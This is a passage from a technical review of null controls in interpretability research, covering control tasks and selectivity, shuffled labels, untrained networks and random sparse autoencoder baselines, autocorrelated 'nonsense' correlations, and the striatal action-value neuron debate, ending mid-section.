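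Zhu and Rudzicz also calculate that selectivity and gain, when both are measured by loss, differ only by terms that don't matter for choosing a probe. Their experiments support this less than they claim. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between selectivity and gain was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They call this high agreement because switching between accuracy and loss within a single method gave similar correlations, between 0.06 and 0.18. It would be more accurate to say that none of these measures agree much on which probe is best. Belinkov's review calls selectivity and gain almost equivalent both theoretically and empirically, but the empirical claim seems too strong.

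### Control accuracy depends on the network too

Zhu and Rudzicz's calculation assumes that the random labels are independent of the activations. This assumption fails when each word has one fixed label, because anyone who can identify the word from the activations can look up its label. This matters little when comparing probes on the same activations, since they all have the same information about the word, but it does matter when comparing layers or networks.

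Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran into this problem with a new kind of probe in *Probing via Prompting*. They left GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, unchanged and placed a series of vectors, called a prefix, before the sentence. They trained the prefix so that the model would predict the label next. They compared this probe with a linear probe and an MLP, both on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. Accuracies are in percent.

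| Probe | Part of speech, trained | Control task, trained | Part of speech, random weights | Control task, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Control accuracy depends on the network's weights as well as the probe's ability to memorize. It fell for all three probes when the weights were random, and for the prefix it fell from 74.48% to 7.66%, barely above the 6.58% for always guessing the most common label. The prefix would be the worst of the three probes by selectivity, since it had the lowest in the trained network, at 19.80. But it would be the best by another common standard, because it learned almost nothing about parts of speech when the weights were random.

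The likely explanation is that the control task has two parts. The probe must identify the word from the network's representations and store the word's label in its own weights. If a network makes words easier to identify, control accuracy rises and selectivity falls, even with the same probe. This fits Hewitt and Liang's suggestion about ELMo's two layers. Low selectivity therefore isn't always caused by a fault in the probe, and a difference in selectivity between two networks might only reflect how clearly each one preserves the identity of its input.

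### Shuffled labels in recent studies

Researchers now use the term "control task" more loosely. Barez and colleagues define one as assigning random labels to inputs, without requiring the same label each time an item recurs. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, assigns each question one fixed random answer from A to D. If no question is in both the training and the test data, a probe can't use what it memorized, and its expected control accuracy is 25% however flexible it is. Selectivity is then accuracy above chance. In this study, selectivity was over 25 points at one position in the model's processing and under 10 at another.

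Some studies apply the original idea to something other than words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives the same random label to every activation vector from the same position in a chain of reasoning. A probe can predict these labels only by recognizing the position. The study also shuffles the real labels within each position to test whether the probe does more than predict each position's success rate.

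Most often, researchers shuffle the labels among the examples and retrain the probe. Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, used this control in a study of question answering from retrieved documents. For each of 2,391 questions, they made three sets of five documents: one with the answer, one without it, and one with two conflicting answers. They replaced real names with invented ones so that language models couldn't answer from memory. They then trained a linear probe to predict, from a model's activations before it answered, which kind of set the model had been given. The probe's accuracy on new questions ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 across 16 models. With shuffled labels, average accuracy fell to 0.332 (standard deviation 0.013), close to the one-third expected by chance.

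This result rules out errors in the procedure that would give high scores whatever the labels, such as test labels leaking into the training data, but it doesn't measure the probe's capacity. Huq and colleagues also tried a probe with a hidden layer, which raised validation accuracy from 0.73 to 0.83 for one small model, OLMo-2-1B. Shuffled labels couldn't show whether that gain came from the network or the probe, because both probes would score about one-third on them. Shuffling also can't rule out simple cues in the text. To check for those, the researchers trained a classifier on word frequencies alone, and it reached only 0.356.

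In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), the researchers shuffle only the training labels and leave the activations and test labels unchanged. They say this tests whether a probe's success depends on the match between labels and activations, and not just on the balance of the labels or how they fit the probe. They use a separate control with short strings of characters from the text to see how much a probe could predict without the language model.

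Scores with shuffled labels also vary, and an average can hide this. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) probes for correctness in medical question answering and measures performance by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so chance is 0.5. With shuffled labels, the average over all layers was 0.488, which the paper describes as a collapse to near chance. But the best layer reached 0.622 for one combination of model and writing style. The scores with real labels were between 0.710 and 0.770. If those also come from the best layer, they should be compared with the best shuffled-label layer, and their lead over chance is roughly half what the average suggests.

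In small samples, even a single probe with no choice of layers can do well on shuffled labels. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) tests networks trained on recordings of electrical activity in the brain. The researchers shuffled the patients' diagnoses 100 times and retrained the probe each time. A probe that distinguished Alzheimer's patients from healthy people scored 0.860, and none of the shuffled runs did as well (p = 0.0099). Another probe scored 0.670 at telling Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia. The shuffled scores for that task averaged 0.517 with a standard deviation of 0.106, and about nine of the 100 shuffled runs did at least as well as the real diagnoses (p = 0.099).

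## Untrained networks and random dictionaries as a test of the model

Random targets and shuffled labels show how well a probe does when the target is unrelated to the input. A real target is usually related to the input, and almost any network passes some of its input along, so a probe can beat every random target on a network that has learned nothing. To check for this, some researchers keep the real target and replace the network, most often with an untrained copy that has the same architecture and random weights. If the probe does as well on the copy, its success doesn't depend on what the network learned.

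### What an untrained network still carries

Suppose the network that reads a series of numbers is a transformer with one attention layer and random weights. Each number x enters the residual stream as x·u, where u is a random vector. At each position, the attention layer takes a weighted average of the vectors up to that point and multiplies it by a random matrix W. If the initial weights are small, attention gives all positions nearly the same weight. After t numbers, the residual stream is then approximately

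h = xₜ·u + mₜ·Wu

where xₜ is the latest number and mₜ is the average of the numbers so far. Since u and Wu point in different directions, a linear probe can recover mₜ almost perfectly. For the series 4, 7, 1 and 8, it would return about 4, 5.5, 4 and 5, and it would do equally well on new series. Random targets would raise no suspicion, because the probe would fail on them. Only the untrained copy reveals that the running average comes with the architecture.

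An untrained language model carries at least three kinds of information. It has a random vector for each token, the same wherever the token occurs, so a probe can learn any label that depends mainly on the word. If the architecture adds a vector for each position, random vectors identify the positions as well as learned ones do. Attention also averages the tokens roughly evenly, which preserves information about which words are in the text but little about their order, and the words alone are often enough to guess whether a film review is positive.

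Further layers don't necessarily destroy this information. A random square matrix W almost always has an inverse, so if the weights w extract a quantity from a vector x, a linear probe can extract the same quantity from Wx:

((W⁻¹)ᵀw) · (Wx) = w · x

Nonlinear steps can lose information, but the residual stream also carries the earlier vectors forward.

Probes can succeed on untrained networks. On GPT-2 with random weights, Li, Cotterell and Sachan's MLP probe correctly labeled the part of speech of nearly half the words. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that a simple probe on BERT with random weights also predicted the sentiment of film reviews with nontrivial accuracy on held-out sentences.

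### Choosing what to randomize

In an influential 2018 study, Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman compared trained and untrained LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one word at a time. Probes for grammatical labels did very well on LSTMs with random weights, but no longer did so when given less training data. This is probably because a probe needs many examples to memorize the labels of individual words from random vectors. Control tasks also measure this kind of memorization.

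Other methods of explaining networks have the same problem. According to *Dead Salmons*, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network's answer, can still look plausible after researchers randomize the weights. Methods that search for the circuit responsible for a behavior can also find one in a random network. The paper therefore proposes a significance test that uses a randomized network as the null hypothesis. For probing, this test removed some false discoveries and substantially reduced effect sizes. The test is most needed when an effect is large compared with chance but not compared with a randomized network.

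Randomizing every weight is only one option, and researchers can keep more of the trained network to ask a narrower question.

| Replacement network | What it keeps | What an equally high score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and input | The signal doesn't need training |
| All weights random except the token vectors | Also the learned token vectors | The token vectors are enough |
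| One block random | The rest of the trained network | The signal doesn't need what that block learned |
| An early training checkpoint | Whatever the network had learned by then | The signal appears early in training |

*Dead Salmons* also lists random orthogonal transformations, which rotate the activations without changing the distances between them. An unregularized linear probe scores the same after the rotation because its weights can rotate to match. This control is useful only for claims about individual coordinates, such as the claim that one coordinate tracks energy.

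### Sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers

Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by whether its units seem to have recognizable meanings. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether that requires a trained language model. They used models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters from a family called Pythia, and trained autoencoders on several versions of each model:

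- the trained model;
- the model as it was before training;
- a model with new random weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
- the same kind of random model, but with the trained token vectors;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so that a token had a different vector every time it occurred.

The last version was the negative control. Its weights were trained, but the input no longer identified the words.

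For each autoencoder, the researchers sampled 100 units. They had a language model describe each unit from the text that activated it most, and then use that description to judge whether marked words in other examples activated the unit. They scored these judgments by AUROC, for which chance is 0.5. In the largest model they tested, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control was near chance. Autoencoders on the random models also reconstructed the activations about as well as those on the trained model.

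These similar scores don't mean that the units were alike. Heap and colleagues measured how a unit's activation was distributed over different tokens:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the unit's total activation that falls on token i. H is zero for a unit that responds to just one token and grows as the activation spreads over more of them. In the trained model it rose from layer to layer, but in the random models it stayed low. So the random models mostly produced units for single words, which are easy to describe and get good scores. A high H is not enough to show that a unit is abstract, however, because H was also consistently high in the noise control.

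Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why random networks yield such tidy units. First, language may already have a sparse structure, in which only a few of many possible concepts are present at once. If a token's vector is x = Dz, where z lists the active concepts and D gives each one a direction, then multiplying by a random matrix gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but keeps the same concepts active. Second, random networks may make their inputs sparser. In small experiments, a random network's outputs had a fairly sparse structure even when its inputs were Gaussian noise. Heap and colleagues don't settle which explanation matters more in transformers.

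Earlier studies had found a clearer difference between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues (2023), whom the paper cites, found that interpretability scores separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones. The smallest Pythia models tested fit this result, since their random versions scored relatively low, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. A chess concept such as a knight fork depends on the relative positions of several pieces, so a unit that responds to a single token can't capture it. An untrained network is therefore a harder control to beat when the target is closely tied to individual words.

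### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model trained and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder computes

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder, W_enc, determines which units respond to an activation vector x and how strongly, while f sets most of them to zero. The decoder, W_dec, has one direction per unit and adds up the directions of the active units to rebuild x. The researchers made three partly random versions:

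1. The frozen decoder keeps every unit's direction at its random starting value, so only the encoder and the constants learn.
2. The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but its cosine similarity with the starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.
3. The frozen encoder keeps the random weights that determine what each unit responds to, so only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

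They trained these and ordinary autoencoders on 500 million tokens of text, mainly using layer 12 of Google's language model Gemma-2-2B. Each autoencoder had 73,728 units. The table gives averages over three training runs for BatchTopK, a popular design, with about 160 active units per token.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one unit | Sparse probing, five units | Causal editing |
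|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder rebuilds the activations. Sparse probing selects the units that best separate examples of a concept, such as positive reviews, and trains a probe on them. Causal editing swaps parts of the activations between two subjects, such as Paris and Tokyo, and tests whether this changes the intended fact (the city's country) without changing others (the language spoken there).

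The paper's main claim is that random baselines match trained autoencoders, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. These figures use the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline matches the trained autoencoder on all three. Among the baselines, the frozen decoder has the best sparse probing score but does poorly on causal editing, while the soft-frozen decoder does well on causal editing but worse on sparse probing. In comparisons across two models and three layers, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 tests of explained variance, 21 of 30 tests of sparse probing with one unit and 20 of 30 tests of causal editing. With only three runs per version, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two versions are equal.

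The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 in any new direction that training favors. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a unit can align with a real feature about 30 times as closely as chance would allow. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has almost no chance of lying within 0.8 of any starting direction, but a unit doesn't need to match a feature that closely to be useful. They also tried a minimum cosine of 0.95, which still allows a learned component of 0.31. Sparse probing scores fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and causal editing scores from 0.728 to 0.681, so the scores don't require a learned component as large as 0.6.

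The frozen encoder is a purer test, since random weights determine what its units respond to. Only about 30% of its units scored above 0.7 for interpretability, where guessing would give 0.5. Some learning, though not much, thus seems necessary for most units to score well.

The causal editing score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5. On Gemma's layer 19 and on a layer of Llama-3-8B, the trained autoencoders scored between 0.51 and 0.53, and most of the random versions scored between 0.48 and 0.52. The trained and random versions may have scored alike there only because none of the edits did much.

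Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether good reconstruction implies that an autoencoder has found the right features. They created artificial 100-dimensional activations, each the sum of an average of 20 directions from a known set of 3,200, some much more common than others. They then trained four autoencoder designs with 3,200 units, one for each direction. All four explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK closely matched only 3 directions. TopK had no such advantage on Gemma, where its partly random versions again came close to the trained one.

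The random baselines cast doubt on whether a good score shows that the autoencoder has discovered the model's own features. A random direction that happens to point partly along the difference between positive and negative reviews will separate new reviews too, and among tens of thousands of units, some are likely to do this reasonably well. The baselines don't cast doubt on whether Gemma encodes sentiment or other concepts, because they all use activations from the trained model. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not of autoencoders in general.

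### A test that random dictionaries fail

Karl Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, describes a measure that separates trained dictionaries from random ones. Li trained several autoencoders on the same layer of a vision model, each from a different random starting point, and paired each feature in one with the feature in another whose direction was most similar overall. He then removed the feature from the model's activations, separately removed its partner, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output:

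error = Σ‖second change − first change‖² / Σ‖first change‖²

A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. In three settings with the vision models DINOv2 and SigLIP, between 12% and 70% of the pairs passed. None passed when the second autoencoder had a frozen random decoder or when Li shuffled the pairs among the trained features.

The zero for random decoders is close to inevitable. At the layer where the removal takes place, the error for a pair is

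1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ is the similarity of their activation patterns and r is the ratio of their strengths. Even with the best possible r, the error is 1 − (cρ)², so it can be 0.25 or less only if cρ is at least 0.87. A random direction in hundreds of dimensions will almost never be that close to a learned one. Later layers could in principle make the two changes more alike, but that would be unlikely to rescue many pairs.

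The more informative result is that up to 70% of the trained pairs passed, which means many features don't depend on where an autoencoder's training started. This doesn't show that the vision model's training created these features, because both vision models were trained in every condition. Autoencoders might also agree on an untrained vision model, for instance about units for simple colors or edges.

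### Random projections of real activations

A random mixture of real activations still contains real information, which is why the frozen encoder scored above chance. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* makes the same point about random projections. The study trained probes to predict from a language model's activations how a story describes a person's conduct, such as whether an action was intentional. For one comparison, the researchers replaced each activation vector z with 64 random weighted sums of its entries:

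z̃ = Rᵀz

The entries of R are random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/64, and R is the same for the training and test examples. The researchers call this a compression comparison rather than a chance baseline because z̃ retains part of the original representation.

A simplified calculation shows how much information can remain after a random projection. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in the study, has activations with 4,096 dimensions. If the activations for intentional and unintentional actions have the same spread in every direction and their averages are 8 standard deviations apart, the best linear probe would be right more than 99.99% of the time. Projecting onto 64 random dimensions reduces the separation by a factor of about √(4,096/64) = 8, to one standard deviation, and the best probe would then be right about 69% of the time. With shuffled labels, it would be right 50% of the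 time. A researcher who treated 69% as chance would greatly underestimate how much information the activations contain.

The loss could also be much smaller. If the activations vary along 64 directions or fewer, a random projection to 64 dimensions almost certainly loses nothing, because a linear probe can undo it. The probe would then score the same on the projection as on the original activations, even though the signal was real. When training examples are scarce, it might score higher on the projection, since a probe with 64 inputs is less prone to overfitting than one with 4,096.

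In the study, the original probes generally outperformed the random projections, which suggests that 64 random combinations did not preserve everything the probes used. Accuracy stayed near 50% with shuffled labels, and this is evidence that the probes' success wasn't due to chance.

### Training effects and lucky features

The untrained copy shows how much of a score depends on training, which no random target can show. In the energy study, for example, the text given to Qwen preserves how fast the masses oscillate, which may be related to energy. A coordinate of an untrained Qwen could correlate with energy just by mixing the digits in the prompt. If the untrained model did as well as the trained one, the result would be weak evidence of what the model had learned.

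An equal score doesn't show that the trained network lacks the quantity. The random transformer above computes a running average, and a trained one might compute it the same way and use it in its predictions.

Comparing a trained network with a single untrained one offers little protection against a lucky choice of feature. If neither network encodes energy and a researcher picks the best of 5,120 correlations in each, the trained network will have the larger correlation about half the time, provided that the two networks' activations have a similar structure and so produce chance correlations of about the same size. One untrained network also gives only one draw from the null distribution, so the p-value can't be below 0.5. Reaching 0.05 would take at least 19 untrained networks. If the study also used autoencoders, each network would need its own. Korznikov and colleagues report about 12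 hours of computing per autoencoder on one graphics processor, so 19 would take about 228 hours for a single layer.

Chance correlations can also come from the choice of examples, and adding more untrained networks would not remove them. With only 20 trajectories, the high-energy ones might happen to contain more of a certain digit pattern. If the trained model represents that pattern more clearly than the untrained ones do, an energy probe will score higher on it than on any of them, even if it does not encode energy. Shuffling the energies among the trajectories would show how often such coincidences arise.

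## Random targets that keep the structure of the real one

Some targets drift or oscillate, and others have the same value for every example from one person, text or simulation. Independent random numbers have neither pattern, which makes them too easy to beat as a control, according to the fourth view of null controls.

The statistician Udny Yule described the problem in 1926. Between 1866 and 1911, the death rate in England and Wales and the share of marriages held in the Church of England both fell, with a correlation of about 0.95. Yule called this a nonsense correlation. Shuffling the 46 yearly death rates would rarely have produced a correlation beyond 0.3 in either direction, so the coincidence would have looked like strong evidence.

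### How many observations a slow series is worth

If a coordinate and a target are unrelated but both change slowly, a reading where both happen to be above their averages will probably be followed by a few more like it. Each of these readings raises the correlation, although they all reflect a single coincidence.

The lag-one autocorrelation of a series is its correlation with itself one step later. Call it a for the coordinate and b for the target, and suppose that it fades to a² and b² after two steps, a³ and b³ after three, and so on. For a long series, the variance of the chance correlation r is then

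Var(r) ≈ (1/n) · [1 + 2ab + 2(ab)² + 2(ab)³ + …] = (1/n) · (1 + ab)/(1 − ab)

With n independent pairs it would be about 1/n. The slow series therefore behave like a smaller number of independent pairs, the effective sample size:

n_eff ≈ n(1 − ab)/(1 + ab)

With 1,000 readings and a = b = 0.95, ab is 0.9025 and the effective sample size is 1,000 × 0.0975/1.9025, or about 51. The standard deviation of chance values of r is roughly 1/√n_eff, so it rises from 0.03 to 0.14. The table gives other cases with 1,000 readings.

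| a | b | Effective sample size | Chance spread of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 600 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 51 | 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 10 | 0.32 |

In the first row, the coordinate drifts but the target consists of independent random numbers. Because b is zero, the drift does not affect the spread, however slow the drift is. A researcher using this control would treat any correlation beyond about 0.06 as significant. If the real target drifts with b = 0.95, about two-thirds of unrelated coordinates with a = 0.95 would pass that threshold.

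The formula assumes that each series keeps returning to a fixed average, which a random walk doesn't do. With two random walks, taking more readings doesn't narrow the spread of r. Oscillating series need a more general version of the formula, which adds up the product of the two autocorrelations at every lag. If both series oscillate at nearly the same frequency, those products stay large over many lags, and r depends mostly on whether the peaks happen to line up.

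Groups reduce the effective sample size in a similar way. Suppose the n readings come in groups of m, the target is constant within each group, and two readings of the coordinate from the same group have a correlation of ρ. Then

n_eff ≈ n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 20 groups of 32 readings, as in the energy study, the effective sample size is 640 if ρ is 0, about 39 if ρ is 0.5, and 20 if ρ is 1.

### Action values and random-walk neurons

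Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, argue that neuroscientists had overlooked this problem in a well-known line of research. Many studies had reported that between 10% and 40% of neurons in the striatum, a brain region involved in learning from reward, represent action values. An action value is the reward that an animal expects from an action, much like the Q-values that Demircan and colleagues looked for in Llama. The usual analysis had three steps:

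1. Estimate the value of each of two actions on every trial from the animal's past choices and rewards.
2. Regress the neuron's spike count (how often it fired) on both values.
3. Call it an action-value neuron if exactly one of the two coefficients is significant, with a t-value beyond 2 in either direction.

The cutoff of 2 assumes that the trials are independent. To see what happens when they aren't, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner that chose between two actions over about 174 trials. The reward probabilities changed between four blocks, so the estimated values rose and fell slowly as the learner adapted. The researchers then simulated 20,000 neurons unrelated to the task. Each neuron's firing rate started at 2.5 spikes per second and followed a random walk, changing on every trial by a random step with a standard deviation of 0.1.

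The usual analysis classified 42% of these neurons as action-value neurons, compared with the 9.5% expected by chance. It also classified 42% of simulated neurons that did represent an action value, so a positive result did not help distinguish the two kinds of neuron.

The activity of real neurons doesn't necessarily follow a random walk, so the researchers also paired real recordings with action values from simulated sessions, which the neurons could not have represented. The analysis still classified 36% of 89 neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% of 39 neurons from the auditory cortex of anesthetized rats as "action-value neurons". It did the same for 43% of neurons recorded in two areas of the rat basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum.

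Doubling the number of blocks in the experiment did not reduce the share of false positives. Two earlier studies had tried to correct for neurons' drift, one by shuffling spike counts within each block and the other by adding the counts from previous trials to the regression. Both methods still misclassified unrelated neurons. Shuffling within a block keeps the block's average but erases any drift inside it, so the shuffled neurons are less prone to chance correlations than the real neuron.

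Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein propose a different test. A neuron that represents action values should correlate better with the values from its own session than with those from sessions on other days. They regressed each neuron's activity on the action values from every session and required the result for its own session to be among the most extreme 5%. Values from another session rise and fall about as slowly as the real ones but can't have influenced the neuron.

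| Neurons | Usual test | Swapped-session test | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, representing an action value | 42% | 29% | 9.5% |
| Simulated, following a random walk | 42% | about 10% | 9.5% |
| Recorded in rat basal ganglia | 32% | 3.6% | about 2% |

The last row uses a stricter 1% cutoff and pairs 214 neurons with the values from their real sessions. The drop from 32% to 3.6% suggests that most of the apparent action-value neurons reflected nonsense correlations. The 3.6% is still a little above chance, but the excess is hard to judge because each neuron counts three times, once for each phase of the experiment. The swapped-session test also misses more real action-value neurons than the usual test.

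Changing the experiment can avoid the problem. In another simulation, the researchers mixed four pairs of reward probabilities at random from trial to trial, with a color to show which pair applied. They regressed the spike counts from the last 200 of 400 trials on the true probabilities, which no longer drifted. This identified 59% of the neurons that represented action values and only 8.5% of the random-walk neurons. Regressing on the learner's estimated values still gave false positives, because those estimates still changed slowly. Researchers who probe language models usually write the prompts themselves, so they could often randomize the order of the target's values in the same way.

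### A reply from researchers who had found action values

Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, reanalyzed their own earlier recordings from 27 rats over 383 sessions. They used the swapped-session test and three others:

- The pseudosession test replaces the animal's behavior with 500 simulated sessions from a learning model fitted to the same animal. Kenneth Harris proposed this approach in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (2020).
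- Phase randomization keeps the real behavior and replaces the neuron's activity with artificial series that fluctuate at the same speeds.
- An amplitude-adjusted version of phase randomization also keeps the original spike counts, in a new order.

With simulated neurons unrelated to the task, all four tests gave about 5% false positives, the expected rate. With the real neurons, the three new tests found significantly more action-value neurons than chance in seven of the eight brain areas. The swapped-session test tended to find fewer, but still significantly more than chance in several areas, including part of the striatum.

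Shin and colleagues argue that swapping sessions can be too strict a test. In their experiments, the better side switched at the start of every block, and blocks lasted about 40 trials. The action values in any two sessions therefore tended to rise and fall together, or in opposition if the sessions had started on different sides. A neuron that really represented action values would correlate with both the real values and the "random" ones taken from another session, so the test could miss it.

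The pseudosession test also has a weakness, which may explain why it usually found more action-value neurons than the swapped-session test. Shin and colleagues suggest that animals may change in ways the learning model leaves out, such as a slow loss of motivation. Real sessions from other days would include that change, but simulated ones wouldn't.

The two papers also differ on whether adding previous spike counts to the regression is enough. It failed in Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's simulations but worked in those of Shin and colleagues, probably because the simulated neurons were different. Shin and colleagues matched theirs to the real neurons' average correlation between consecutive trials, 0.19. The underlying firing rates had a correlation of 0.8 between consecutive trials, which falls to about 0.01 after 20 trials (0.8²⁰). But Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein are concerned with correlations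 that last for tens of trials. A noisy neuron whose firing rate drifts slowly could also have a correlation of 0.19 between consecutive trials, so a method that works on Shin and colleagues' simulated neurons might fail on it.

The swapped-session results are therefore the strongest part of the reply, because that test does not rely on a model of how neurons drift. They are good evidence that at least some of the value signals are real.

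Random targets can't address Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's other main objection, that neurons representing a related variable can be mistaken for action-value neurons. They simulated a learner that adjusts its choices directly, without computing action values, and neurons that represent its probability of choosing an action. The usual analysis classified 38% of these neurons as action-value neurons, because that probability is correlated with the estimated values. When Shin and colleagues checked their own action-value neurons, most also responded to the sum of the two values or the difference between them. The share that responded to an action value alone ranged from 0% to 22.7% across areas. Their reply is therefore better evidence for value-related signals than for neurons dedicated to action values. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* later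 reported that estimated action values modulated the responses of some of the 5,109 units recorded in the striatum of eight mice.

### Ways to make a structured random target

The methods from this dispute also work for neural network activations, as do several others. They differ in how much of the real target's structure they keep.

| Random target | What it keeps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
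| Target from another session or input | Everything the sessions have in common | Too strict if the sessions are too similar |
| Target from a simulated session | Whatever the simulation reproduces | Loses anything the simulation leaves out |
| Circular shift | The values and almost all of their order | Offers few distinct draws |
| Phase-randomized series | Autocorrelation | Spreads the drift evenly over time |
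| Whole trajectories reassigned | The course of each trajectory | Needs enough comparable trajectories |
| Labels shuffled within positions or bins | The mix of labels in each position or bin | Loses continuity between positions |

A circular shift moves the target along by some number of steps and moves the values that fall off the end to the start. Shifting the running averages 4, 5.5, 4 and 5 by one step gives 5, 4, 5.5 and 4. The values stay in the same order except where the old end meets the old start. However, if the series changes slowly, a shift of 101 steps gives almost the same target as a shift of 100. If 1,000 readings stay correlated for about 50 steps, there are only about 20 distinct shifts, no matter how many the researcher tries.

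*Learning to Read Out* uses circular shifts to find out when a language model's output layer reorganizes during training. The researchers track six kinds of change between neighboring checkpoints and look for a period when several are high together. For the null comparison, they shift each measure in time independently, which preserves its peaks but breaks their alignment with the peaks in the other measures. The 32 checkpoints give 31 intervals, so a single measure has only 31 possible positions. Shifting all six independently gives almost 900 million combinations, although many are nearly alike. In three Pythia models, the combined score peaked between training steps 512 and 1,600, within the first few percent of training.

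Phase randomization uses the fact that any series of n numbers is a sum of waves:

xₜ = Σ Aₖ cos(2πkt/n + φₖ)

The amplitudes Aₖ determine how quickly the series fluctuates, and the phases φₖ determine when the peaks occur. Keeping the amplitudes and drawing new phases at random gives a series with the same autocorrelation but peaks at different times. The new values are normally distributed, so they poorly match spike counts or sparse autoencoder units that are usually zero. The amplitude-adjusted version corrects this by rearranging the original values to follow the rank order of the new series.

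Phase randomization isn't suitable for every drifting target. A running average moves a lot over the first few numbers and hardly at all after a thousand. A phase-randomized version would move about as much at the end as at the beginning, so it would not reproduce chance correlations that arise from the early movement.

If the network reads many series, the researcher can instead match its activations on one series with the running averages of another. Each average then keeps its large early movements. This control also helps identify a coordinate that only counts how many numbers the network has read. If the target tends to rise with position in every series, the counter will correlate with it, but about as well with the averages from other series. A circular shift would break the link between position and target, so the counter would correlate better with the real target than with the shifted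 one.

The bracket task in *Refit the Probe* shows what reassigning whole label sequences preserves. A network reads a series of opening and closing brackets, and the label at each position is the number of brackets still open. Every bracket changes this number by exactly 1, so it is odd after the first bracket, even after the second, and so on. A probe given only the position can therefore rule out half of the possible answers. If a researcher gives each input the whole sequence of labels from another, the control keeps this advantage. Shuffling the labels individually would remove the advantage from the control and overstate how much the probe had learned from the network's activations.

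### Shuffling within positions and bins

Researchers can also choose a property that might explain a probe's success and shuffle labels only among examples that share it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* does this with position. The study has a model reason step by step, then copies an activation vector from one of the steps into a second run, where the model must answer immediately. The label is whether the second run gives the correct answer. Vectors from earlier positions lead to correct answers more often than later ones.

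Shuffling the labels among vectors at the same position keeps each position's success rate but randomizes which questions are labeled as successes. The table gives average AUROC over 25 tasks, where chance is 0.5.

| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

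Success rates by position explain only a small part of the real score. The real probe beat this control in all 25 tasks for both models, although in one task with Qwen the difference was only 0.042.

This shuffle breaks up runs of identical labels within a question. If a question is easy for the model, many consecutive vectors may be labeled successes, but the shuffle draws each position's label separately. The shuffled labels are therefore more independent of each other than the real ones, and their scores vary too little. This hardly matters for most tasks, because the gap is large and the researchers tested each probe only on new questions. It could matter for the task with a gap of 0.042. Swapping whole label sequences between questions would preserve the runs, but many sequences wouldn't fit because the chains of reasoning have different lengths.

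*Learning to Read Out* applies the same idea to properties of words. It compares each category of words, such as animals, with matched random words. It also puts words into bins by frequency, number of characters, the length (norm) of the word's vector and other simple properties, then shuffles the category labels within each bin.

Bin width involves a tradeoff. In a wide bin, the words can still differ in frequency, so the shuffle removes some of the relation between frequency and category that it should keep. Narrow bins leave too many labels unchanged. If a bin contains one animal and one other word, half of all shuffles leave both labels as they were, and a word alone in its bin always keeps its real label. The control then retains some of the real labeling that it should remove.

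### Shuffling people instead of recordings

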